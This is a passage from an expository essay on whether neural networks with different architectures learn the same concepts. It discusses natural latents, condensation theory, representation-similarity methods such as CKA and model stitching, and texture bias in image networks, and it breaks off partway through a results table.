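No exact natural latent exists in this case, because it would have to be a function f₁(X₁) that always equals some f₂(X₂). Since all four combinations of the bits occur, f₁(0) and f₁(1) must both equal f₂(0), so the latent is a constant, and a constant cannot mediate between two correlated bits. Alice's choice of X₁ mediates perfectly, but someone who sees only X₂ is missing 0.47 bits of it. Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that any latent computed from the two observations has redundancy errors of at most H(X₂ | X₁) and H(X₁ | X₂). Both are 0.47 bits here, so Alice's latent has the largest error possible.

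If there is a hidden bit, more observations can expose it. Suppose there are 50 imperfect copies of Z instead of two, divided into two groups of 25. A majority vote within each group recovers Z with an error rate below one in a billion. Z is then very nearly a natural latent between the groups, and every agent who predicts both groups correctly must hold it. Wentworth and Lorell use the same grouping for 1,000 rolls of a die. Because the error bound grows with the number of parts, treating the rolls as two blocks of 500 gives a much tighter bound than treating them as 1,000 separate parts. So in the 90% case, agents are free to choose between latents because they have so little to observe.

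### Where architecture comes back in

The theorem assumes equal predictions, and no two trained networks predict exactly alike. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, gives an example in which nearly equal predictions lead to very different natural latents. A channel carries a million random bits. Alice is almost sure that it works and the output will match the input. Bob is almost sure that it is broken and the output will be unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions, the usual measure of difference, is only about 50 bits, which is tiny beside a million. But Alice's natural latent is the entire message and Bob's is empty, and each meets the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit.

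It is unclear in what sense these two agents are close, since Bob would change his mind as soon as they saw the channel work once. The example matters most for situations that training never covers, where architecture does affect predictions, as it did for strings with unusually many ones. The post partly fixes the problem by building the latent from random redraws of each part of the data given the other parts. Latents built this way stay close when the predictions are close, but the bound weakens as the number of parts grows.

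Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into parts. Suppose the four observed bits of the first small case are written in a row as S, N₁, S, N₂. If Alice divides them down the middle, S is the natural latent. If Bob puts the two copies of S in one part and the two noise bits in the other, the parts are independent, and the only natural latent between them is an empty one. Architectures come with their own divisions. A vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches, while a convolutional network works up from neighbouring pixels. However, a researcher can choose a division afterwards, such as the left and right halves of the photograph, and apply the theorem to both networks if both predict one half correctly from the other. The built-in division therefore has more effect on which concepts are convenient for a network to use than on which ones it must contain.

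The third requirement is that a natural latent exists. For two observables X₁ and X₂, an exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. Approximate natural latents are likely in systems where a few quantities stay fixed while everything else is scrambled. When there is no natural latent, as in the 90% case, the theorem gives no guarantee, and an architecture's simplicity bias can determine whether a model uses X₁, X₂ or Z.

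How many natural latents exist also depends on how strictly one defines redundancy. A discussion under *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) uses the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches. One batch is not enough to recover the exact bias, so strict redundancy fails. But both batches give about the same estimate, which meets a looser condition and makes the bias a "stochastic" natural latent. Whether the bias is above or below a half passes the strict test, because either batch is usually enough to tell. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists", tried to prove that a stochastic natural latent always comes with a strict, or "deterministic", one of comparable accuracy, but a step in the proof was invalid. A new proof followed a year later. The result is useful in practice because stochastic natural latents are easier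 to look for in data.

The largest gap is that one latent can be a function of another without being easy to read from it. Suppose Bob stores 100 random-looking bits whose parity is S. His latent determines S completely, so the theorem holds, but someone who reads any 99 of the bits learns nothing about S. This is possible because conditional entropy measures missing information and ignores the work of extracting it. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* notes in a footnote that "determined by" means only that the conditional entropy is near zero, which may not imply other senses of the phrase. In *The Plan*, the 2025 update to his research plan, John Wentworth (2025) concedes that the theory tells us much more about what information a system must pass around than about how the system will represent it. Architecture mostly affects the representation.

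### Bandwidth and robustness

Wentworth and Lorell have an intuitive argument, which they have not proved, that closes part of this gap. A system that predicts some observations from others, with limited bandwidth in between, should tend to represent natural latents, because they are the smallest mediators. A system that must not depend too heavily on any single input should also tend to track them, because they are the largest redunds.

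The intuition about bandwidth holds exactly in the first small case. If Bob can carry only one bit from X₁ to his prediction of X₂, and his predictions must be as good as possible, that bit has to be S or its opposite, which leaves no room for N₁ and R. In the 90% case, the latent under the same limit depends on the order in which a network receives its data. A system that predicts X₂ from X₁ will carry X₁, and one that predicts X₁ from X₂ will carry X₂.

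Bandwidth depends partly on architecture. If the argument is right, the pressure towards natural latents should be stronger in a recurrent network with a small memory than in a wide transformer, which has access to every earlier position. Limited size and training noise probably put some pressure on every network, but the theorem doesn't establish how much is enough.

### Is the latent in the gas or in the observer?

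The theorems are about probability distributions. Nobody has proved the separate claim, about physics and psychology, that the world is full of natural latents and that these match ordinary concepts.

One objection is that the summaries depend on the observer even for a gas. To describe a gas with a few numbers, a physicist has to treat vast numbers of molecular arrangements as the same, which is called coarse-graining. The laws of mechanics do not determine which arrangements to group together. To use Boltzmann's formula for entropy, for example, the physicist has to divide the possible positions and velocities into cells, and the calculated entropy depends on the size of the cells. An observer with different instruments or interests might group the arrangements differently and get different variables.

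Wentworth replies with what he calls the territory-first view. In *The Plan* he argues that the gas itself determines which summary is best. In ordinary air, each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about the molecules' positions by very roughly 200. Even if an observer knew each position to within 10⁻³⁰ metres, far finer than an atomic nucleus, the uncertainty would reach the size of a molecule after about nine collisions, or a little over a nanosecond. From then on, energy, number of particles and volume are the best available summary for a person, an alien or a superintelligence, however different its architecture.

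The reply also applies to observers with unusual interests. Someone who only wants to know where one molecule will be in a minute can't predict it any better than those three numbers allow. An observer's interests still determine which questions it asks, and its instruments determine which parts of the world it gets information from, but neither can recover the information that the collisions have destroyed. I think this answers the objection for gases at equilibrium.

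It is less clear how far the answer extends beyond simple cases like a gas, because a forest or a conversation has no such clean split between what lasts and what vanishes. A commenter on *The Plan* accepts natural abstractions in general but makes an exception for concepts that depend on the architecture of the mind that has them, such as love, humour and probably consciousness. Wentworth also proposes training networks with several architectures on data from the physical world and looking for what they represent in common. He describes this side of the problem as much more wide open than the physics.

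### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) adds a second uniqueness result, which covers whole systems of concepts instead of a single latent. *Condensation*, a 2025 introduction to the theory, explains it with an information desk where clerks keep notebooks tagged with the questions they help to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The goal is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch, however much is stored. If two notebooks repeat the same facts, a visitor who asks about both topics makes the clerk fetch those facts twice. Moving the shared facts into their own notebook with both tags avoids this.

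*Elementary condensation*, a 2026 post, gives an example in which a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic (cat or dog, hammer or saw). Each word takes 2 bits to store, one for the topic and one for the choice. If each word has its own notebook, answering a question about two words requires reading 4 bits, although the two words together contain only 3 bits of information. Storing the topic once, in a notebook tagged for all three words, reduces this to 3 bits. If the topic's notebook is tagged for only the second and third words, the first word needs its own copy of the topic, and a question about the first two words again requires reading 4 bits.

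A condensation is perfect when answering any set of questions requires reading exactly as many bits as the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that if two condensations of the same data are perfect, then for any set of questions, the notebooks whose tags include all of those questions, taken together, hold the same information in both condensations. An approximate version covers imperfect condensations, where some information may have leaked into neighbouring notebooks.

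According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026), the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this theorem. Any natural latent gives a condensation, with the latent in a notebook that has every tag and each part of the data in its own notebook, and this at most doubles the error. So condensation extends the earlier result and is not independent evidence for it. Eisenstat's theorem doesn't mention architecture either, but it makes similar assumptions. Both agents have to start from the same questions with the same probabilities, and the theory ignores how much computation it takes to get an answer from the notebooks.

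Good condensations don't always exist, even approximately, and parity is again the simplest counterexample. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits and X₃ their parity. Any two of the three are independent, so no pair has shared information to put in a common notebook, and each variable needs 1 bit of its own. Answering a question about all three then requires reading 3 bits, although the answer contains only 2 bits of information.

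Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes a case in between, a random walk that moves one step up or down at each tick. One agent might summarize a walk of 1,000 ticks by its position at tick 500 and at finer cut points, while another chooses different cut points. Neither choice is better. The two sets of latents do not match one to one, but a few positions in one set nearly determine each position in the other. If the second agent knows the positions at ticks 490 and 510, its typical error about tick 500 is 2.2 steps, compared with 22 if it knew only where the walk began. Eisenstat wants a theorem that covers such few-to-one matches in general. He expects the same difficulty in visual scenes, where the rough position of a tree and the shape of one branch are not cleanly separate in scale.

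That is weaker agreement than the natural abstractions hypothesis calls for, since the agents can translate between their concepts but do not share them. According to *Condensation*, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and prefers to think of concepts that agents have in common, without any universally correct set. His own theorem, however, does single out a correct set wherever a perfect condensation exists. Whether trained networks come close enough to that condition for the theorem to apply is an open empirical question. *Elementary condensation* scores features from small language models by how well they condense short texts, but it does not test the prediction that two high-scoring descriptions will agree.

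## How can one test whether two networks have the same concepts?

Researchers cannot compare two networks unit by unit. Two copies of one architecture that start from different random weights usually spread similar information over different units, and networks of different architectures may not have the same number of units. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a convolutional network that represents a Persian cat with 512 numbers and a transformer that uses 2,048. Any comparison method must therefore be designed to ignore some differences, and its scores are hard to interpret without knowing which ones.

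Four common methods start by running the same inputs through both networks and recording the activity at a chosen layer of each. Linear CKA and neighbour overlap then compare how the two networks arrange those inputs. Model stitching and relative representations test whether the later layers of one network can use the other's activity.

### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare networks. Let X be a table with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each unit in a layer of the first network, and let Y be the corresponding table for a layer of the second network. The calculation has three steps.

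1. Subtract from each column its average.
2. For each network, multiply every pair of rows together (the dot product). The result is an n-by-n table showing how alike the network makes each pair of inputs.
3. Multiply the two n-by-n tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the two tables.

A little algebra shortens this to

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two networks' similarity tables are proportional, and 0 if no unit in one network correlates with any unit in the other. Rotating a network's activity, reordering its units or multiplying everything by the same number makes no difference. Stretching one direction more than the others does.

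Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to change when a layer's activations are stretched more in some directions than others, and they justified this with a theorem. If a layer has as many independent units as there are inputs, a linear map can move the inputs' activations anywhere, so a score that ignored every invertible linear map would be the same for any two such layers. Some convolutional layers do have more units than the training set has images. Kornblith and colleagues also found that the activations of networks with different random initializations vary most along similar directions, so the stretching carries information.

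The main evidence for CKA was that it can match corresponding layers of two networks that differ only in their random initialization. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) repeated the test in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network with eight layers to choose from, CKA identified the correct layer 96% of the time. For a small vision transformer with twelve layers, it did so 35% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, though none of the other five measures they tried did better. The original result therefore holds for convolutional networks but much less well for transformers.

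### Four photographs

An invented example shows how CKA can go wrong. Two networks see four photographs, in this order: a cat by day, a cat by night, a car by day and a car by night. Network X has a single unit with activations a = (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates cats from cars. Network Y has the same unit and a second one with activations b = (1, −1, 1, −1), which separates day from night.

Here XᵀX is 4 and YᵀX is (4, 0), so the numerator is 16. YᵀY has 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its Frobenius norm is √32, or about 5.66. CKA is 16 / (4 × 5.66), or about 0.71.

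If b becomes three times larger, the diagonal of YᵀY becomes 4 and 36, its size rises to 36.2, and CKA falls to 16 / (4 × 36.2) = 0.11. But unit a has not changed, so it is still as easy to tell from Y whether a photograph shows a cat. Multiplying b by s gives a CKA of 1/√(1 + s⁴), which is 0.01 at s = 10.

CKA can also be high when two networks have different concepts. For example, a network that has only unit b cannot tell a cat from a car, but its CKA with Y, whose b is enlarged, is 0.99. Y's CKA with a network that shares the missing concept is close to 0.

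A CKA score shows how similar two networks are in the parts of their activity that vary most from input to input. How much a unit's activity varies is a poor guide to what the network needs for its task.

This happens in trained networks too. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a small network learned to report the value of one bit in a list of 32 and the parity of four others. It did both correctly on new lists. In the last layer before the output, the easy task, reporting the single bit, accounted for over 50% of the variance and parity for about 5%, although the network's final step was the same for both.

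Comparisons between networks then went wrong in the same way as in the four photographs. The experimenters used representational similarity analysis, a relative of CKA that correlates two tables of distances. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained on the easy task alone and very different from one trained on parity alone. In some cases, networks trained only on hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easier tasks than like others trained on the same hard tasks. This is partly because networks learn simple features first, and those features take up more of the activity. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap. Another cause is that a network can compute parity in several ways, whose intermediate steps do not translate into one another.

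Parity is also the task on which the LSTM and the transformer differed. If simplicity biases make architectures differ mainly on hard features like this one, CKA will tend to miss the differences. CKA can also suggest a difference where there may be none. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that CKA scores between recurrent networks trained on three simple tasks clustered by architecture. Given the example of the four photographs, that alone does not show that networks in different clusters solved the tasks differently.

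### Neighbour overlap

Neighbour overlap discards distances and keeps only the question of which inputs are close together. For each input i, a researcher lists the k inputs with the nearest activity in network X, does the same in network Y, and counts how many appear on both lists. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, write the score as

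overlap(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖˣ(i) ∩ Nₖʸ(i)| / k,

where Nₖˣ(i) is the list for input i in network X. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, unrelated networks would share about one neighbour in a hundred, so a score of 0.2 is far above chance even though it looks low beside a typical CKA score.

A high nearest-neighbour overlap score shows that two networks place the same inputs close together, but it gives little information about how they arrange groups of inputs relative to one another. For example, if every cat's ten nearest neighbours are the same ten cats in both networks, the overlap for cats is perfect even if one network places cats next to dogs and the other places them next to cars.

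The score is less sensitive than CKA to one very large unit, unless that unit changes which inputs are nearest neighbours. Then the score can drop abruptly. In the example with k = 1, if b is 0.9 times the size of a, the nearest neighbour of the cat by day is the cat by night in both networks, and the overlap is 1. If b is 1.1 times the size of a, the nearest neighbour of the cat by day in Y is the car by day, and the overlap is 0, while CKA only falls from 0.78 to 0.64. With thousands of inputs the change would be more gradual, but it would still depend on variance.

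You and colleagues add two refinements. Their global version joins all n inputs using the n − 1 links with the shortest total length, then counts the links that two networks share, which shows whether the networks also agree on how groups connect. Their distance-aware version gives a shared neighbour less credit the more the two networks disagree about how far away it is. A 10% disagreement reduces the credit by about 9% on the tolerant setting and removes practically all of it on one of the stricter settings. Across models of images and text, agreement about which inputs belong together held up much better than agreement about distances.

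Raw scores also need a baseline, because they can rise with network size alone and untrained networks can score high too. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, which gives networks of 30 and 40 layers 1,200 chances at a high score. To correct the scores, You et al. shuffle one network's inputs so that they no longer match the other's, then take the best score over all layer pairs. They repeat this many times to find a threshold c that the shuffled scores rarely exceed. The corrected score is (raw − c)/(1 − c), or 0 if the raw score is below c. With c = 0.10, a raw score of 0.25 becomes 0.17.

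### Model stitching

Model stitching asks whether one network can use what another has computed. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, took up the technique from a 2015 paper by Lenc and Vedaldi. To stitch A into B, a researcher

1. picks a layer in each network,
2. freezes the weights of both,
3. feeds A's activity at its chosen layer through a small trainable map into the layers of B that come after B's chosen layer,
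4. trains only the map, and
5. compares the stitched network with B on test data.

The loss in performance is called the stitching penalty. It has interpretable units, such as percentage points of accuracy, whereas a CKA score of 0.8 does not.

The map connecting the two networks has to be weak, or it could make up for differences between them. Bansal and colleagues let it mix the channels at each position of an image, or the numbers that describe each word or patch in a transformer, but not combine different positions. To check that such a map could not hide differences, they stitched an untrained network into a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially at late layers. When two networks have the same architecture, the natural choice is to connect corresponding layers. Different architectures have no such correspondence, and even the shape of their activity may differ, so the researcher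 must try many pairs of layers and choose a map that also converts the shape. Bansal and colleagues warn that this takes care.

"Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations" tested whether successful networks all differ inside (the "snowflakes" picture) or are all alike (the "Anna Karenina" picture). The results favoured the second. Networks with the same architecture and different random starts could be stitched together at every layer with almost no loss of accuracy. A network trained without labels and one trained with them had CKA scores between 0.35 and 0.9, depending on the layer, but stitching them never lowered accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 images even improved a network trained on 10,000. All of these pairs shared an architecture, though, so the results are weak evidence about whether concepts depend on it.

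In the four-photograph example, stitching Y into X works however large b is, because the map passes on a and drops b. Stitching X into Y fails if Y's later layers have to output both the object and the time of day, because X holds no information about the time. If they have to output only the object, stitching X into Y works too. A stitching score therefore always depends on the task.

There are also two ways to train the map. In task loss matching, the map learns whatever makes the stitched network give the right answers. In direct matching, it learns to reproduce B's own activations at that layer, which for a linear map has an exact least-squares solution. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes how this least-squares fit can serve as a similarity score.

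Task loss matching is the usual choice, but it has performed poorly in tests. *Model Stitching* (2022) reported high accuracy for small convolutional networks even when the stitch joined layers expected to have quite different representations. Balogh and Jelasity then ran an easier test by stitching a network to itself. Each layer should match itself best. It always did under direct matching, but under task loss matching it did so in 64% of cases for ResNet-18 and 24% for the vision transformer.

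To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to tell a layer's normal activity from unusual activity. The detectors could usually separate the stitched activity from the normal activity completely. The map had produced patterns that no real image produces but that still led the later layers to the right label. This happened for some layers even when the map was initialized as the identity, which already works perfectly.

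Direct matching avoids this problem but shares CKA's weakness. A map from X to Y, with its enlarged b, reproduces a perfectly but leaves 90% of Y's variance unexplained, even if Y's later layers never use b. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, bounds the error after stitching. Strong alignment therefore implies that stitching will work, but weak alignment, as in the four photographs, doesn't show that it will fail.

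### Networks that use different cues

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether stitching can succeed between networks that rely on different features. They used versions of a handwritten-digit dataset in which each digit could have its own background colour, so a network could learn to use shape, colour or both. At every layer they tried, a network that relied on colour could be stitched into one that relied on shape, and the stitched network scored higher than the shape network alone.

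One possible explanation was that the colour network still carried some information about shape. To test this, they trained one network on plain patches of colour and another on grey digits, then trained and tested the stitch on plain patches. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy, against 99% for the digit network on its own task, even though the patches contained no digits.

Next they replaced the first network with ten clusters of random vectors, one per class, each made by adding noise to copies of a single random vector. These clusters also stitched perfectly into the digit network. They then stitched such clusters into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy was about 4% when they stitched before the second block of layers but 97% before the third, well above the ImageNet network's normal 76%. When they stitched photographs processed by an ImageNet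 network into the final layer of a network that recognizes birdsong, accuracy was 88%, compared with the birdsong network's 78% on birdsong.

Smith and colleagues think the common factor is clustering, and a geometric argument supports them. If a layer sorts its inputs into ten tight clusters, a linear map can send the ten centres to any ten points, provided the centres are in general position and the layer has at least nine dimensions. If the later layers of the second network have a region for each of ten classes, the map only needs to send each cluster to the right region. When Smith and colleagues made the noise clusters more spread out, accuracy fell. They also stitched a network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that images of 0 had to be classified as 1, and the stitch succeeded in the later layers.

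Stitching failed to distinguish the colour and shape networks even under the standard procedure, on images where both cues were present. This result therefore avoids the objection that several of these tests change the task, which Bansal and colleagues never did. Smith and colleagues add that a failed stitch also proves little, since training may not have found a good map. Balogh and Jelasity disagree and accept failure under task loss matching as evidence that two networks differ. It is fair to count such a failure as some evidence, at least after a thorough search, because task loss matching is so good at finding tricks.

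### Testing what a network ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a repair based on what each network treats as the same. They start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents a real photograph. They then train the map on these artificial images, so that the stitched network responds to them as the second network does, and test it on ordinary photographs.

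If the first network recognizes cats only by the colour of a planted pixel, its artificial "cat" image may contain that pixel but no cat. A second network that detects actual cats will not classify the image as one, so the map learns from misleading outputs and fails on real photographs. If both networks rely on the same cues, both should classify the image as a cat, and the map learns correctly.

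Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this with networks trained on small photographs, some with planted pixels whose colour revealed the class. Under ordinary stitching, the network trained with planted pixels looked highly similar to a normal one in the deep layers, however they trained the map, including by direct matching. Under the new procedure, its similarity quickly fell to chance, while two normal networks with different random starts stayed much closer. The new procedure also largely stopped the map from exploiting cues that neither network had learned. It works only if the map learns from the second network's responses, because training the map on the true labels alone gave scores much like those from ordinary stitching.

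The method is new, and Athanasiadis and colleagues have so far tested it only on image classifiers. They point out that no independent standard exists for judging how similar two networks really are.

### Why one direction is not enough

Bansal and colleagues saw the asymmetry of stitching as an advantage, since it can show that one representation is better than another. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that it also limits what a single stitch can establish. They call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a task Y if neither adds any information about Y once the other is known:

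I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

In the terms of natural latents, two representations Z₁ and Z₂ each mediate between the other and the answer Y when I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0 and I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0. Z₁ stitches perfectly into the later layers of Z₂'s network exactly when the first condition holds. If Z₁ contains all the information Z₂ has about Y, a sufficiently powerful map can extract it. If it does not, no map can supply the rest, because a map cannot create information. The proof assumes that the later layers make the best possible use of Z₂.

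So functional similarity requires a successful stitch in each direction. For example, the activity entering a layer can always be stitched into the activity leaving it, because the layer itself is a suitable map, but the reverse may be impossible if the layer discarded information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore score each direction by the stitched network's accuracy as a fraction of the original's and keep the lower score. On the four photographs, stitching Y into X scores 1, but stitching X into Y scores lower because the network must report both object and time of day, so the pair gets that lower score.

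Maps used in practice cannot extract all the information in a representation, so Almudévar and Ortega also define a version of similarity based only on the information that a limited set of maps can extract. This partly fixes a weakness of the theorem about natural latents, under which a bit is present even when it is encoded in the parity of 100 other bits. A linear map cannot extract such a bit, so the bit is missing under a measure limited to linear maps.

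Two-way stitching does not answer Smith and colleagues' objection, though. On images in which colour and digit always go together, colour and shape determine the label equally well. If one network represents colour and the other represents shape, neither representation adds any information about the label to the other, so the definition counts them as functionally similar. Almudévar and Ortega's theorem suggests a way to make the test stricter, because two representations that are similar for a fine-grained task must also be similar for any coarser version of it. Networks that stitch both ways for naming a dog's breed will also do so for telling dogs from cats, but the reverse need not hold. The most demanding task is to reconstruct the input.

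### Relative representations

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) introduces a way to stitch networks without training a map. The method uses a set of reference inputs, called anchors, and describes every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor, which depends only on the angle between the two patterns of activity. With 300 anchors, each input becomes a list of 300 numbers, however many units the network has. A classifier trained on these lists from one network can then classify inputs using the lists from another.

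The method gives the same result if a network's activity is rotated, reflected or rescaled overall, but not if all of it is shifted away from zero. It assumes that retraining a network leaves the angles between its representations of inputs roughly unchanged. Moschella and colleagues tested this on two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, which represent words as lists of numbers and came from different training data. For 20,000 shared words, the average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01. When the researchers instead described each word by its similarity to 300 anchor words, the average rose to 0.86, and roughly half of each word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both sets. Among about 2,000 networks trained on one classification task, the better ones also tended to be closer, by this method, to a single good reference network.

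Later work found weaker results for cosine similarity with randomly chosen anchors. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, tested it on photographs in 20 broad categories, using 300 anchors, one convolutional network (RexNet) and three vision transformers, one of them a hybrid with convolutional layers. A classifier trained on RexNet's raw activity scored 82 out of 100. One trained on a small transformer's relative representations and then tested on RexNet's relative representations scored only 57.

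This loss probably doesn't reflect a difference between architectures, because most of it appears even between two transformers. A classifier trained on a larger vision transformer scored 75 when it received the small transformer's activity, and one trained on RexNet scored 71, compared with 90 for the small transformer's raw activity.

Svendsen and colleagues recovered most of the loss with two changes. They replaced the random anchors with learned averages of many inputs, and cosine similarity with a product that first centres the activity and rescales every direction to the same variance (whitening). The score rose from 57 to 79. In a test on product reviews, a classifier trained on a German language model and applied to the output of a French one improved from 67 to 92, where guessing gives 50. Most of the difference between the networks was a shift and a stretch, which a simple linear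 map can undo.

The photographs show the same thing. With the cat by day and the car by day as anchors, one can classify a photograph as a cat if it is more similar to the first than to the second. In network X, the two similarities differ by 2 for every photograph. In Y with the enlarged b, the rule still works, but the difference shrinks to 0.2, so a little noise could reverse it. A rule that classifies a photograph as a cat whenever its similarity to the first anchor is positive is also perfect in X, but it gets two of the four photographs wrong in Y. Whitening shrinks b back to the size of a and restores the difference of 2.

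Whitening makes a high score less informative because it ignores more of the differences between networks. Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019 that a method that ignores every linear distortion cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs. Broad categories also make a test easier. In *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025), the original cosine method averaged 91% accuracy for stitched vision models on a dataset with ten classes, 78% on one with 100 and 55% on ImageNet, which has 1,000. These averages also reflect the difficulty of each dataset, so only part of the decline is due to the method. Researchers have continued to develop the approach, and Maiorca's thesis builds fourteen methods on shared reference inputs, several of which no longer depend on cosine similarity alone.

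### Four methods and an untested question

| Method | Question it answers | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Do the two networks agree on what varies most across the inputs? | Large but unimportant features drown out small, important ones |
| Neighbour overlap | Do the two networks put the same inputs next to each other? | It ignores distances and needs correction for chance |
| Model stitching | Can one network's later layers do their task with the other's activity? | Networks that rely on different cues can pass, as Smith and colleagues showed |
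| Relative representations | Do the two networks place inputs at the same angles to a set of anchors? | Shifts and stretches of the activity look like real differences |

None of these methods tests whether two networks would extend a concept to new cases in the same way. Each compares networks on a sample of inputs, usually drawn from the same source as the training data. For example, the last layers of the LSTM that tracks parity and the transformer that seems to count ones could sort random bit strings into the same two groups. CKA would then be close to 1 and stitching would work both ways, even though the two networks give different answers on strings with unusually many ones.

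Invariance-aware stitching comes closest to testing whether two networks have the same concepts, because it trains the map between them on images unlike any photograph, but it still scores that map on ordinary photographs. A researcher who wants to learn how a network would extend a concept has to choose cases on which the candidate concepts disagree. Inductive bias probes do this by training a network further on a few examples and recording how it treats the rest.

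## Do image networks with different architectures learn the same concepts?

Image networks with different architectures share a small set of broad features. The cues they use to name an object depend more on their training than on whether they use convolution or attention. Architecture makes the clearest difference in small networks trained on a few thousand images. In larger networks, the main evidence for a lasting difference does not separate the effect of architecture from that of other factors.

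### Cats with elephant skin

A network could learn to recognize cats in photographs by their outline or by their fur. The two cues agree on almost every training image, so only unusual images can show which one a network relies on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 such images with an algorithm that repainted one picture with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these images to people and to four convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet.

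When people correctly named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9% of the time. This percentage, called the shape bias, was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Convolution therefore doesn't force a network to rely on texture, but ordinary photographs allow it to. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most outlines, still had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full network. On the repainted images, the modified network scored 10.0% and the full network 79.0%. Because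 much of ImageNet can be classified without outlines, a network's inductive bias partly determines which cue it uses.

### Architecture, data and augmentation

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied what pushes that choice towards texture. One cause was augmentation, which means randomly altering training images. Engineers commonly train on random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A crop that small often loses an animal's outline but still shows its fur.

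ResNet-50 trained with random crops had a shape bias of 19.5%. Adding random changes of colour, blur and noise raised it to 36.1%, and requiring every crop to cover at least 64% of the photograph raised it to 48.7%. When Hermann and colleagues applied the changes more often and trained three times as long, it reached 62.2%, but ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

Replacing convolution with attention had a much smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues swapped every convolutional layer in a ResNet-50 for an attention layer and kept the training settings the same. Shape bias fell slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%, although it would be expected to rise if convolution were keeping it low. However, their attention layers attended only to a small neighbourhood of each position, so the experiment provides little evidence about attention across a whole image.

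These experiments give a rough idea of the effect sizes. Repainting the training images changed shape bias by 59 percentage points, and augmentation with longer training changed it by 43. The most and least shape-biased of the four original convolutional networks differed by 26 points, which is not small, but all four belong to one architecture family.

The networks also contained more information about shape than they used. Hermann and colleagues froze two trained networks and fitted simple classifiers to their internal activity to identify the shape and texture of each repainted image. In the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an early network, the classifiers identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%, where guessing would give 6.25%. In ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, they identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%. In both networks, shape became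 harder to identify in the final steps before the answer. A texture-biased network can therefore hold information about both shape and texture but base its answer mostly on texture. This is more favourable to the natural abstractions hypothesis than the networks' behaviour suggests.

### Disputes about the texture claim

Around 2021, two studies reported that vision transformers relied less on texture than convolutional networks did. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites those studies, but its own results undercut the comparison.

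They first criticize the repainted images because the algorithm covers the background with texture as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole image receives far more texture than shape. The textures also carry colour and bits of outline. The volunteers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into squares and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts such as a wheel or an ear. To weaken texture, they smoothed surfaces with a filter that mostly preserves edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the score on the original photographs.

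| Viewer | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
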